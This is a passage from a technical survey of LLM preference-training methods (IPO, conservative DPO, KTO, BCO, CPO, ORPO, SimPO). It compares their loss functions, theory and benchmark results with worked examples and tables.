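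The experiments all ran on one virtual machine with four processor cores. Azar and colleagues nevertheless write that these "minimal experiments are sufficient to prove" IPO's advantage in learning from sampled preferences. The tests illustrate the algebra but can't establish that IPO produces better language models. Azar and colleagues leave that question to future work.

### Mitchell's reply: assume that some labels are wrong

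Eric Mitchell, who wrote the first implementation of DPO, responded with *A note on DPO with noisy preferences and relationship to IPO*. Later papers date it variously to 2023 and 2024. Mitchell's proposal, conservative DPO, assumes that each label has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, and mixes the ordinary loss with the loss for the opposite label:

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta h)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta h),\qquad h=m_\theta-m_{\text{ref}}$$

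This loss is lowest when the margin is $h=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, or about 22 when $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.1. Training narrows any margin above that value. Real errors in the labels also limit the margin. In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, noise in 5% of the labels cut DPO's final margin from 1,041 to 114, and noise in 20% cut it to 64.

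Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, use Mitchell's method to argue that IPO's squared loss is unnecessary for avoiding the overfitting. They describe each method by its target probability for the human choice. The target is 100% for DPO, $1-\varepsilon$ for conservative DPO, and $\sigma(1/2)$, or 62.2%, for IPO, as if about 38% of the labels were wrong. Conservative DPO with $\varepsilon = 0.378$ and $\beta = \tau$ therefore has the same best margin as IPO on a pair with one label. The two still train differently, because IPO's gradient grows in proportion to the distance from the target, while conservative DPO's gradient has a fixed upper limit.

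Mitchell's conservative DPO is a good reply on overfitting, since a small change to DPO's loss produces a finite optimum. It doesn't answer the objection to log-odds, because it still uses the Bradley-Terry model to interpret disagreement. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes both conservative DPO and a "conservative IPO" that combines Mitchell's idea with IPO.

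### A family of convex losses

In February 2024, six of the seven IPO authors and four colleagues placed the methods in one family. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) writes the loss on a pair as $f(z)$, where $z=\beta(m_\theta-m_{\text{ref}})$ and $f$ is a convex function that slopes downwards at zero. A convex function's slope never decreases from left to right.

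| Method | $f(z)$ | Effect of training at large margins |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1+e^{-z})$ | Widens them further, with ever less force |
| SLiC, as amended | $\max(0,1-z)$ | None once $z$ reaches 1 |
| IPO | $(z-1)^2$ | Narrows them until $z$ is 1 |

In this notation, $\beta$ is $2\tau$ for IPO. Google's RSO paper had already paired the logistic and hinge losses with two standard classifiers. Tang and colleagues generalise the idea and list three more classification losses, including AdaBoost's exponential loss, that nobody had yet turned into a preference method.

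They also extend DPO's central argument. Minimising any loss in the family over policies gives the same result as fitting a reward model with that loss and then finding the best policy under the KL penalty. The argument therefore doesn't require the logistic loss, although the reward that the policy maximises does depend on which loss is used. With the squared loss, that reward is the average win rate plus a constant, which gives a second way to derive IPO.

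The losses are especially similar at the start of training, when the margins are small and any smooth $f$ is close to $f(0)+f'(0)z+\tfrac12 f''(0)z^2$. The linear term raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the quadratic term keeps the policy near the reference model. IPO's loss has exactly this form. DPO's quadratic term is half as strong relative to its linear term, so DPO needs a larger $\beta$ to keep the policy equally close to the reference model. On a summarisation task, Tang and colleagues found similar peak performance across the losses after tuning $\beta$ for each.

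Their analysis also weakens the claim that IPO always keeps the policy close to the reference model. The quadratic term penalises changes only on answers in the dataset, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF applies to answers the policy generates. Whichever loss is used in training, a policy can stay close to the reference model on the dataset's answers but drift from it on the answers it generates.

The "SLiC" in this family differs from the method that Zhao and colleagues published in May 2023. Tang and colleagues say they leave out its supervised term, but they also put the reference model inside the hinge, a change Liu and colleagues made in RSO. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), Calandriello, Guo and colleagues credit Liu and colleagues with this change but call the amended formula the SLiC loss for the rest of the paper. Tianqi Liu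 and Rishabh Joshi, who co-wrote SLiC-HF, are also co-authors of that paper. Later work such as *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) repeats the classification and cites Zhao and colleagues for SLiC.

Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, which offers IPO as a setting, also alters the method. According to its documentation, the IPO loss follows the paper in averaging the log-likelihoods over an answer's tokens, but the formula in the IPO paper uses the probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, an average margin of 5 would be a total margin of 500, so the same $\tau$ allows much larger changes with averaging.

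### Online IPO and the preference game

IPO's win rate depends on which answers the policy is compared with, so a policy that beats the answers in an old dataset may not do well against stronger ones. Calandriello and colleagues therefore studied an online version, in which the current policy writes both answers and a trained preference model picks the better one. This version uses the same loss, but its data change as the policy improves.

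They compared it with the game used in Nash-MD, a separate preference-training method that one of them, Rémi Munos, had proposed with others in 2023. Two players each choose a policy, and each is rewarded when people prefer its policy's answer and penalized for KL divergence from the reference model. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. Such an equilibrium can exist even when preferences are circular and no single answer is best.

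The link to IPO comes from its closed form. Against fixed opponents $\mu$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\mu)/\tau}$. When the policy supplies its own opponents, $\pi$ takes the place of $\mu$:

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\pi)/\tau}$$

A policy that satisfies this equation is the best response to itself, so it is the equilibrium of the game. Calandriello and colleagues also prove that the average update in online IPO is the same as in self-play, where a policy trains against a copy of itself. Self-play is one extreme of Nash-MD, which otherwise draws opponents from a mixture of the current policy and the reference model.

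Online DPO's solution doesn't generally match the equilibrium. With two possible answers, it does so only when people split evenly between them. But online IPO has to generate text during training and needs a separate preference model, so it loses much of the simplicity that made DPO attractive.

### What IPO took from DPO and what it added

As a training method, IPO is an extension of DPO. It uses the same preference pairs, frozen reference model and reference-corrected margin, and its derivation relies on the same closed form and cancellation. Azar and colleagues say they start by following Rafailov and colleagues, and they mark where they depart from them. Replacing a logistic loss with a squared loss is standard in classification, and conservative DPO has a finite target margin without this change.

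The new theory is the ΨPO objective and its consequences. It shows that RLHF and DPO both implicitly chose the log-odds, explains why that choice can cancel the KL penalty, and gives IPO an interpretation that doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry model. The proof that single recorded choices can replace unknown win rates is also new relative to DPO, and it makes the objective usable with ordinary preference data. IPO's simpler optimum has helped later theorists. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives results for IPO from an explicit formula for its best policy, but for DPO it generally has only an equation that the best policy must satisfy, and some of the corresponding results are weaker. The game-theoretic result is due to Calandriello and colleagues, since the original paper treated the opponents as fixed.

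## KTO: learning from single ratings instead of pairs

IPO changed how the loss treats a preference pair but still needed pairs, which are scarce outside research datasets. A chatbot's users rarely see two answers side by side, though they may press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under the one they got. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) learns from such ratings. Each answer in its training data is labelled good or bad, and the data need not contain a second answer to the same prompt.

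KTO came from both Stanford University and a company, Contextual AI. The paper lists Kawin Ethayarajh and Dan Jurafsky under Stanford, Winnie Xu and Niklas Muennighoff under Contextual AI, and Douwe Kiela under both. Contextual AI's *archangel ppo pythia1 4b*, the page for one of the released models, cites the 2023 technical report with only the company as the institution. In the company's launch post, Ethayarajh attributes DPO to "Stanford researchers" and KTO to "we" at Contextual AI. The post argues that KTO is commercially useful because every company has customer conversations it can label by whether they led to a sale. It also announces 56 models for other researchers to study, in seven sizes trained with eight methods each.

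### The loss on one answer

KTO uses the implicit reward of Stanford's DPO, which is $\beta$ times the log-ratio

$$s=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

DPO compares this reward with that of the other answer in the pair. KTO compares it with a reference point, $z_0$, which stands for how far the policy has moved from the reference model in general. Written out for each label, as in *SLIME* (2026), a later paper on preference training, the loss is

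$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta(s-z_0))\big) & \text{if the answer is good}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(s-z_0)) & \text{if the answer is bad}\end{cases}$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ (for "desirable" and "undesirable") set how much each kind of answer counts.

In theory, $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Measuring it properly would require the policy to generate text, so Ethayarajh and co-authors estimate it from the training batch. They pair the prompts with answers to other prompts, average the log-ratios of these mismatched answers, and set the average to zero if it is negative. The estimate is rough because the answers come from the dataset rather than from the policy and are unrelated to the prompts. When computing gradients, training treats $z_0$ as a constant.

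The two answers in the first section's pair could instead arrive separately, one marked good and the other bad. Training has moved the good answer's log-probability from −45 to −42, so its $s$ is 3, and the bad answer's from −36 to −38, so its $s$ is −2. With $\beta = 0.1$, $z_0 = 1$ and both weights equal to 1, the good answer is 2 above the reference point, and its loss is $1-\sigma(0.2)\approx0.450$. The bad answer is 3 below the reference point, and its loss is $\sigma(-0.3)\approx0.426$. Both losses were 0.5 before training.

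If the policy had instead become more likely to write every kind of answer in the dataset, $z_0$ would have risen too. At a $z_0$ of 3, the good answer's loss returns to 0.5, as if the model had learned nothing. Ethayarajh and co-authors' intuition for why KTO works is that the model therefore has to learn what makes this particular answer good.

The reference point also gives some protection against DPO's tendency to make both answers less probable. Because $z_0$ is never negative, a good answer's loss falls below 0.5 only if the answer is more probable than under the reference model.

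Without pairs, the normalising term $\beta\log Z(x)$ no longer cancels in the derivation, because KTO's reference point covers many prompts. Ethayarajh and co-authors assume that the term averages zero across prompts. (They state this for $Z$ itself, which is always positive and so can't average zero, but the algebra needs its logarithm.) They also prove that adding a prompt-specific amount to the reward changes how much people value the answers under their model, even though it changes neither the best policy nor the predicted preferences. They use this theorem to argue that a method can fit preferences well without maximising human value. But the theorem is awkward for KTO too, because KTO's objective depends on a choice between rewards that preference pairs can't distinguish.

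### Giving up on hard examples

KTO's loss also has a different shape from DPO's. The table shows KTO's values for a good answer, with $\beta$ at 0.1 and both weights at 1, and DPO's gradient weight at a reference-corrected margin of the same size.

| Distance above the reference point | KTO loss | KTO gradient weight | DPO gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| −20 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
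| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 20 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

DPO makes its largest updates on the examples the model gets most wrong, while KTO barely updates on them. Ethayarajh and co-authors acknowledge that KTO's behaviour helps if those examples are mislabelled and hurts if they are merely difficult. They recommend DPO for preference data with little noise and few contradictions, and KTO when there is more of either.

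A later version of the paper adds a theorem about disagreement between people. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. With $\beta$ at 0.1, DPO's best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. If the reference model made B 100 times as probable as A, the policy would still write B more often, even though most people prefer A. KTO's best policy, with equal weights on desirable and undesirable examples, always writes A.

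Ethayarajh and co-authors consider this an advantage of KTO, but the DPO policy follows the RLHF objective, which weighs the preference against the reference model. KTO's optimum depends on neither $\beta$ nor the reference model. Azar and colleagues had criticised DPO for the same independence when preferences are unanimous, and in KTO a 60% majority is enough to cause it. In practice, the gradient fades, so the policy will usually end up well short of this optimum.

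### What comes from Kahneman and Tversky

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to describe how people choose under uncertainty. Someone offered an 80% chance of $100 might accept a sure $60 instead, although the gamble is worth $80 on average. In the 1992 form of the theory, people judge an outcome $z$ as a gain or loss from a reference point $z_{\text{ref}}$, and its subjective value is

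$$v(z)=\begin{cases}(z-z_{\text{ref}})^{0.88} & \text{for gains}\\[2pt] -2.25\,(z_{\text{ref}}-z)^{0.88} & \text{for losses}\end{cases}$$

The two numbers are medians from experiments with monetary gambles. A gain of $100 has a value of about 58 and a loss of $100 a value of about −129, an asymmetry known as loss aversion. Because of the exponent, each additional dollar gained or lost matters a little less than the one before.

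KTO keeps the reference point and this diminishing sensitivity. It replaces the power function with the logistic function, which is easier to optimise, and dollar amounts with DPO's implicit reward. KTO omits the theory's other half, on how people misjudge probabilities, because users see one answer and not the model's whole distribution of possible answers.

Loss aversion is optional in KTO, and setting the weights equal removes it. For unbalanced data, Ethayarajh and co-authors first recommended choosing the weights so that good answers count between 1 and 1.33 times as much as bad ones overall, whereas Kahneman and Tversky found that losses count more than gains. Ethayarajh and co-authors also concede that a value function for money is almost certainly wrong for text. The form of KTO's loss function was inspired by prospect theory, but that isn't evidence that people value a chatbot's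 answers in this way.

### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and co-authors present KTO as one of a class of losses they call human-aware losses, or HALOs. They presented the class first and named their 2023 report after it. A loss is a HALO if it amounts to subtracting a reference point from a reward and applying a value function that never decreases and is concave for gains, meaning that its slope never increases there. DPO qualifies, with the rejected answer's reward as the reference point and $\log\sigma$ as the value function, and so does the clipped loss used in PPO.

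The conditions are loose. They don't require loss aversion, and DPO meets them even though its value function lacks the flattening for large losses that prospect theory predicts. IPO seems not to meet them, because its implied value declines once the margin passes the target. However, Tang and colleagues' family of convex losses includes both IPO and DPO.

Whether SLiC-HF counts as a HALO depends on the version of the definition. In an early version of the KTO paper, SLiC-HF's calibration loss is a HALO, but the full method is not because of its cross-entropy term. In *Human-Aware Losses for Alignment*, a later set of slides from Princeton, Ethayarajh builds the reference model into the reward, which excludes the original calibration loss too. SLiC-HF's May 2023 formula had not changed between the two definitions, which is a good reason not to settle priority by membership in a class defined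 afterwards. The psychological reading of DPO also does not affect DPO's credit, since Rafailov and colleagues did not propose that reading.

The evidence that being a HALO matters comes from experiments on seven models, four from the Pythia family (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and three from the Llama family (7 to 30 billion). Ethayarajh and co-authors trained them on three public preference datasets and used GPT-4 to compare their outputs with answers from the data. The two HALOs, DPO and a simplified offline PPO, did at least as well as SLiC and a method called conditional fine-tuning at every size, but the gap was significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. Because the four methods differ in many other ways, the comparison can't establish that resemblance to human bias caused the gap.

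A more useful result was that the offline PPO matched DPO on all the models except the largest without a reward model. It gave every preferred answer a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1. If such a crude signal was enough, pairs might be unnecessary.

### Testing KTO without pairs

Most of the KTO experiments still began with preference pairs. Ethayarajh and co-authors marked each preferred answer good and each rejected one bad, which turned $n$ pairs into $2n$ examples. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO across the same seven models. Without supervised fine-tuning, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters. In that setting, the models trained with DPO gave much longer answers, some of which included invented further turns of the conversation.

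Data made from pairs might give KTO an advantage, because each good answer has a bad counterpart in the set. To test this, the team discarded up to 90% of the good examples for Llama-7B and kept all the bad ones, leaving as few as one good example for every 10 bad ones. They raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 to compensate, and KTO still did better than DPO trained on the full data. Discarding bad examples instead gave similar results. *MR-Align* (2025), which adapts KTO to make reasoning models more factual, mentions this tolerance for unbalanced labels as one of its strengths.

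In a stricter test, KTO trained Mistral-7B on only one answer per prompt from the OpenAssistant dataset, which cut the data by 72%. GPT-4 preferred this model's answers to the dataset's in 63.1% of cases, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. The margins of error are nearly four points, so these differences are not significant. The gap between KTO on all the data and DPO was wider with human judges, with win rates of 72.9% and 62.1% over 214 comparisons each. These tests show that KTO doesn't need paired answers, but not how it handles real thumbs-up data, since every label came from a dataset of comparisons or rankings.

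The later version of the paper also takes KTO apart. The team started from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr, and trained it on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated ratings:

| Method | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 36.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 39.9 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 39.7 |
| KTO, reference point fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 38.1 |
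| KTO, penalty of $-\log\sigma$ | 42.5 | 36.4 |

More than half of KTO's lead over DPO came from the maths test, and KTO was 5.3 points behind on a multilingual question-answering test. The last row replaces KTO's penalty with a logarithmic one, which keeps adjusting the model on hard examples, as DPO does. That removed most of the lead, while holding the reference point fixed removed about half. Giving up on hard examples therefore seems to have mattered more than the reference point, at least on this dataset.

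### Other ways to learn from single labels

KTO was not the first method to train a language model on unpaired labels. Its paper cites unlikelihood training as an early example. Conditional fine-tuning, which the paper uses as a baseline, also needs only one label per answer. It puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each training answer, then prompts the trained model for a good answer.

The paper doesn't cite the CRINGE loss, although Adolphs and colleagues had noted that thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 could supply the good and bad responses it needs. Good responses get the ordinary cross-entropy loss. For each token of a bad response, the loss is

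$$\log\big(1+e^{\,a^- - a^+}\big)$$

where $a^-$ is the model's raw score for the unwanted token and $a^+$ its score for a likely alternative. A classifier trained on the same labels can then mark the model's new responses for another round of training. CRINGE thus had KTO's kind of data 15 months before KTO reached arXiv, and used it for open-ended dialogue. Ethayarajh and co-authors were wrong to write that, to their knowledge, nobody had used sparse binary feedback to generate open-ended text. But the methods share little beyond the data, because CRINGE works token by token and has neither a reference model nor a reward for the whole answer.

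Binary classifier optimisation (BCO) is much closer to KTO in form. Jung, Han and colleagues from the Korean company Kakao Brain posted *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* in April 2024, two months after the KTO paper. They cite KTO as the most similar work, while the KTO paper, last revised that November, does not cite BCO. They treat DPO's implicit reward as the score of an ordinary classifier that separates good answers from bad, and prove that the classifier's loss on a pair is always larger than DPO's. Minimising the classifier's loss therefore lowers an upper bound on DPO's loss. For the pair above, with implied rewards of 0.3 and −0.2, the classifier's loss is 1.152 and DPO's is 0.474. The bound is loose here and tightens as the rewards move apart.

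BCO replaces KTO's reference point with the midpoint between the average rewards of good and bad answers. Its loss is otherwise the logarithmic variant in the table above. Jung and colleagues also address a problem that KTO's tests did not cover. If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, its thumbs-up data will be mostly about writing and its thumbs-down data mostly about code, and a model may learn to distinguish the topics instead of good answers from bad ones. They correct for this by giving more weight to bad answers whose prompts resemble those in the good set.

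The two groups' results conflict, with each group finding its own version better. In the KTO paper, the logarithmic variant did worse than KTO. In Jung and colleagues' tests on Anthropic's dialogue data, KTO improved the win rate only about half as much as DPO, while the classifier loss with the midpoint roughly matched DPO.

KTO is an extension of DPO. It keeps the log-ratio reward and the frozen reference model, and Ethayarajh and co-authors present their derivation as departing from Rafailov and colleagues' at the point where the Bradley-Terry model comes in. The loss on a pair split into two single ratings can't be written in terms of the reference-corrected margin alone, so KTO is not a reformulation of DPO. Its own contributions are combining DPO's reward with a shared reference point and a loss that levels off at both ends, and showing, on models of up to 30 billion parameters, that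 single labels can replace pairs.

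## ORPO and SimPO: dropping the reference model

KTO doesn't need preference pairs but keeps DPO's frozen reference model, which takes up memory and adds computation to every training step. Three methods from 2024 remove the reference model: contrastive preference optimization (CPO), posted in January; ORPO, posted in March; and SimPO, posted in May. They compare answers using only the policy's own probabilities.

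Google's SLiC-HF had worked without a reference model since May 2023, but ORPO and SimPO started from DPO and removed its reference model.

### Contrastive preference optimization

In *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024), Xu, Sharaf and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and Microsoft tried to improve machine translation. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate human translations, which are sometimes worse than a good model's. When they compared translations into English from five languages, GPT-4's version scored higher than the human one 79% of the time on one automatic measure and 54% of the time on another.

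They therefore built preference pairs. For each sentence, the two judges scored the human translation, one by GPT-4 and one by their own model, ALMA. The best and worst became the preferred and rejected answers.

To avoid DPO's second network, Xu and colleagues assumed a reference model that gives every translation the same probability. The reference model's margin $m_{\text{ref}}$ is then zero, and DPO's loss depends only on the likelihood margin $m_\theta$. They added a supervised term on the preferred translation:

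$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta\, m_\theta)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

A theorem is meant to justify the substitution. Suppose that DPO's reference model were an ideal policy, one that matched the preferred translations exactly. DPO's loss could then exceed the simplified comparison loss by at most a constant, so reducing the simplified loss also lowers a ceiling on DPO's. But a bound of this kind holds for any reference model, because for all numbers $a$ and $b$

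$$\log(1+e^{\,b-a})\;\le\;\log(1+e^{-a})+\max(0,b)$$

Setting $a=\beta m_\theta$ and $b=\beta m_{\text{ref}}$ gives the bound, with a constant that depends only on the reference model and the data. The theorem therefore gives little reason to think that a uniform reference model is a good substitute for the ideal one.

The method still worked well. Xu and colleagues started from a 13-billion-parameter ALMA model and trained 12 million added weights. For translation out of English, one judge's average score rose from 82.66 to 85.74, whereas DPO lowered it to 82.07. Because the judges had also selected the training pairs, the team asked four bilingual speakers to rate English translations of 400 Chinese sentences. Their average rating rose from 4.86 to 5.16 out of 6.

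Much of CPO's advantage over DPO may come from its supervised term, which SLiC-HF already had, so that advantage doesn't show that the reference model was DPO's problem. When Xu and colleagues added the term to ordinary DPO, DPO also improved considerably, and when they removed it from CPO, CPO got worse.

### ORPO: one training stage instead of two

Hong and colleagues at KAIST designed ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) to start from a pretrained model and learn both the task and the preferences in one stage. DPO's reference model is normally a copy of the SFT model, which ORPO doesn't have because it skips the separate fine-tuning stage.

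A small experiment shows why Hong and colleagues didn't simply fine-tune on the preferred answers. When they did this with OPT-350M, a small open model, on Anthropic's dialogue data, the rejected answers also became more probable. The two kinds of answer share a topic and a style, and cross-entropy puts no direct penalty on the rejected one. In Zhao and colleagues' earlier SLiC-HF experiments, further fine-tuning on the preferred summaries alone raised the win rate by less than seven percentage points, while SLiC-HF-direct raised it by 38.

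ORPO therefore adds a penalty for the rejected answer to the fine-tuning loss. It scores an answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities,

$$P_\theta(y\mid x)=\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The odds of an answer are $P_\theta/(1-P_\theta)$, and the loss on a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=-\log P_\theta(y_w\mid x)\;-\;\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

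In the first section's example, the policy gave the preferred answer a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one −38. If the preferred answer has 60 tokens and the rejected one 40, their averages per token are −0.70 and −0.95, so $P_\theta$ is about 0.497 for the preferred answer and 0.387 for the rejected one. The odds are 0.986 and 0.631, and their ratio of 1.56 gives a penalty of 0.494. The supervised term is 0.70. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the value Hong and colleagues used for Mistral-7B, the total is 0.749, nearly all of it from the supervised term.

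Hong and colleagues chose a ratio of odds over a ratio of probabilities because they wanted a milder penalty. Suppose the preferred answer has a $P_\theta$ of 0.6 and the target log-ratio is 2. The rejected answer's $P_\theta$ has to fall to about 0.17 with an odds ratio, but to about 0.08 with a probability ratio. They argue that the harsher penalty can damage a model that is still learning the task.

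Part of this difference is a matter of scale. Near a $P_\theta$ of 0.5, the log-odds change twice as fast as the log-probability, so multiplying the log-probabilities by 2 has about the same effect. Hong and colleagues illustrated their argument with multipliers of 0.2 and 1. The odds do behave differently at high probabilities, because each answer's gradient carries a factor of $1/(1-P_\theta)$, which is 2 at 0.5 and 10 at 0.9. (The ORPO paper states in one place that this factor amplifies the gradient when the probability is low, which is the wrong way round.)

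ORPO needs two passes through a network for each pair, one per answer, while DPO needs four. Its main results come from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of a GPT-4 model. Mistral-7B, trained with ORPO on the UltraFeedback preference data alone, won 11.33% of the comparisons, and 12.20% with a cleaned version of the data. Zephyr, a Mistral model trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, won 10.99%. Each figure has a standard error of about one point, so ORPO matched the two-stage method but didn't clearly beat it.

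Hong and colleagues also trained smaller OPT models with each method and had a reward model compare the answers:

| Model size | ORPO's win rate against DPO, Anthropic dialogue | ORPO's win rate against DPO, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 41.7% | 48.8% |
| 350 million | 49.4% | 50.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 70.9% | 57.8% |

The trend favours ORPO at larger sizes, but the team tested only three sizes, and the largest is small by 2024 standards. They also tried to train Llama-2 with DPO but could not evaluate the output. They count this in ORPO's favour, but a fault in their set-up is the more likely cause, since other groups had trained Llama-2 with DPO successfully. Hong's own announcement, *Reference-free Monolitic Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO)*, lists one of those models, TÜLU 2, among ORPO's rivals.

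### SimPO: scoring answers by average log-probability

Meng and co-authors, at the University of Virginia and Princeton, objected to DPO's reference model for more than the extra memory and compute it requires. DPO trains on a log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, but only the policy generates answers after training. They describe text generation as an approximate search for the answer with the highest average log-probability per token. A policy can rank a pair correctly by DPO's implied reward and still give the rejected answer the higher average. In their tests, this happened on almost half of the correctly ranked training pairs.

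SimPO (simple preference optimisation) uses the average itself as the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

The target margin $\gamma$ is the amount by which the preferred answer's reward should exceed the rejected answer's. With $\beta$ at 2 and $\gamma$ at 1, the pair above has rewards of −1.4 and −1.9. The lead of 0.5 is half the target, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(-0.5)\approx0.974$. The rejected answer is ahead by 4 on total log-probability, which SLiC-HF compares, but the preferred answer is ahead under SimPO because it is longer and SimPO averages log-probability over tokens.

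The argument from generation is suggestive at best. Beam search with a length correction looks for a high average log-probability per token, but Meng and co-authors produced their AlpacaEval answers by random sampling, which doesn't maximise anything. DPO isn't meant to make every preferred answer more probable than the rejected one, because its optimum also depends on the reference model. Meng and co-authors only hypothesise that the mismatch is linked to DPO's performance, and they concede that they have no rigorous explanation of why SimPO works. *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning* (2024), a Princeton essay, later argued from first principles that averaging over length helps, especially when models have labelled the data.

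The SimPO paper's measurements of length give a more convincing reason for averaging. On held-out data, the rank correlation between an answer's average log-probability and its length was 0.82 for a model trained with SimPO's loss but without the averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. DPO's log-ratio partly corrects for length because the policy and the reference model score the same tokens. A method without a reference model lacks this correction, so it needs another way to correct for length.

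### SimPO's results and ablations

The team trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B in two ways. In the "Base" set-ups, they fine-tuned a pretrained model and then used UltraFeedback's existing pairs. In the "Instruct" set-ups, they started with a finished chat model, generated five answers from it to each UltraFeedback prompt, and used a ranking model to select the best and the worst.

They used AlpacaEval 2, with a statistical correction for answer length, and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions on which GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with those of an earlier GPT-4. The table gives win rates for the Mistral models, including those trained with versions of SimPO that had one component removed.

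| Method | AlpacaEval 2, Base | Arena-Hard, Base | AlpacaEval 2, Instruct | Arena-Hard, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% | 26.8% | 16.3% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 16.6% | 32.1% | 21.0% |
| SimPO, $\gamma=0$ | 16.8% | 11.7% | 30.9% | 20.5% |
| SimPO, no length averaging | 11.9% | 9.4% | 19.1% | 16.3% |

Across the four set-ups, SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard. SimPO raised the Llama-3 chat model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 26.0% to 44.7%, while DPO raised it to 40.3%. The SimPO model scored about 34% on Arena-Hard. A later version of the paper adds a model that was trained on pairs ranked by a stronger reward model and scored 53.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and 36.5% on Arena-Hard.

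Length averaging matters most. Without it, the models wrote long, repetitive text, and SimPO did no better than DPO on any of the four measures. If the team kept the same $\beta$, some of that drop may be due to scale, because a $\beta$ suited to averages makes the loss very steep on totals. The target margin $\gamma$ helped the Base model a lot and the Instruct model only slightly. Raising $\gamma$ kept increasing the share of held-out pairs that the model ranked correctly, but beyond a point the model's own answers got worse and the preferred answers became less probable.

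Removing the reference model brought modest savings, cutting training time by about 20% and memory use by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation. Meng and co-authors note that DPO could use as little memory if developers ran the reference model separately before training.

SimPO's 44.7% on AlpacaEval 2 put an 8-billion-parameter model above Anthropic's much more capable Claude 3 Opus, at 40.5%, which is a reason not to treat the benchmark as a measure of general ability. On grade-school maths, the same Llama-3 model's score fell from 68.7% to 50.7% after SimPO and to 49.8% after DPO. It fell only to 64.6% after ORPO, and Meng and co-authors attribute the smaller drop to ORPO's supervised term. In a later version of the paper, RRHF, SLiC-HF and CPO, which also have a supervised term, kept the score between 66% and 68%, which fits that explanation. The pattern held for the Llama-3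 Base model but not for every Mistral model. For example, RRHF cut one Mistral model's maths score from 28.1% to 4.8%.

### From Google's hinge loss to SimPO

SimPO's loss looks unlike SLiC-HF's because one has a logistic function and the other a maximum. To compare them, write $m$ for whatever margin a method uses. The logistic loss with a target is $-\log\sigma(m-\gamma)=\log(1+e^{\gamma-m})$. For any number $u$,

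$$\log(1+e^{u})=\max(0,u)+\log\big(1+e^{-|u|}\big)$$

Setting $u=\gamma-m$ turns the first term on the right into the hinge loss $\max(0,\gamma-m)$. The second term smooths the hinge's corner. It reaches its maximum of $\log 2\approx0.693$ when the margin equals the target, and shrinks toward zero as the margin moves away in either direction.

| Margin minus target | Hinge loss | Logistic loss | Hinge gradient weight | Logistic gradient weight |
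|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5 | 5.007 | 1 | 0.993 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.313 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.313 | 0 | 0.269 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.007 |

The two losses are nearly the same far from the target, but near it the logistic loss weakens gradually and continues to increase the preferred answer's lead slightly after that lead has reached the required size.

We can turn SLiC-HF's calibration loss into SimPO's one change at a time. Here $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the average per-token log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers.

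| Change | Loss on a pair |
|---|---|
| SLiC-HF's calibration loss | $\max(0,\;\delta-m_\theta)$ |
| Smooth the hinge | $\log(1+e^{\,\delta-m_\theta})$ |
| Scale by $\beta$, with $\gamma=\beta\delta$ | $\log(1+e^{\,\gamma-\beta m_\theta})$ |
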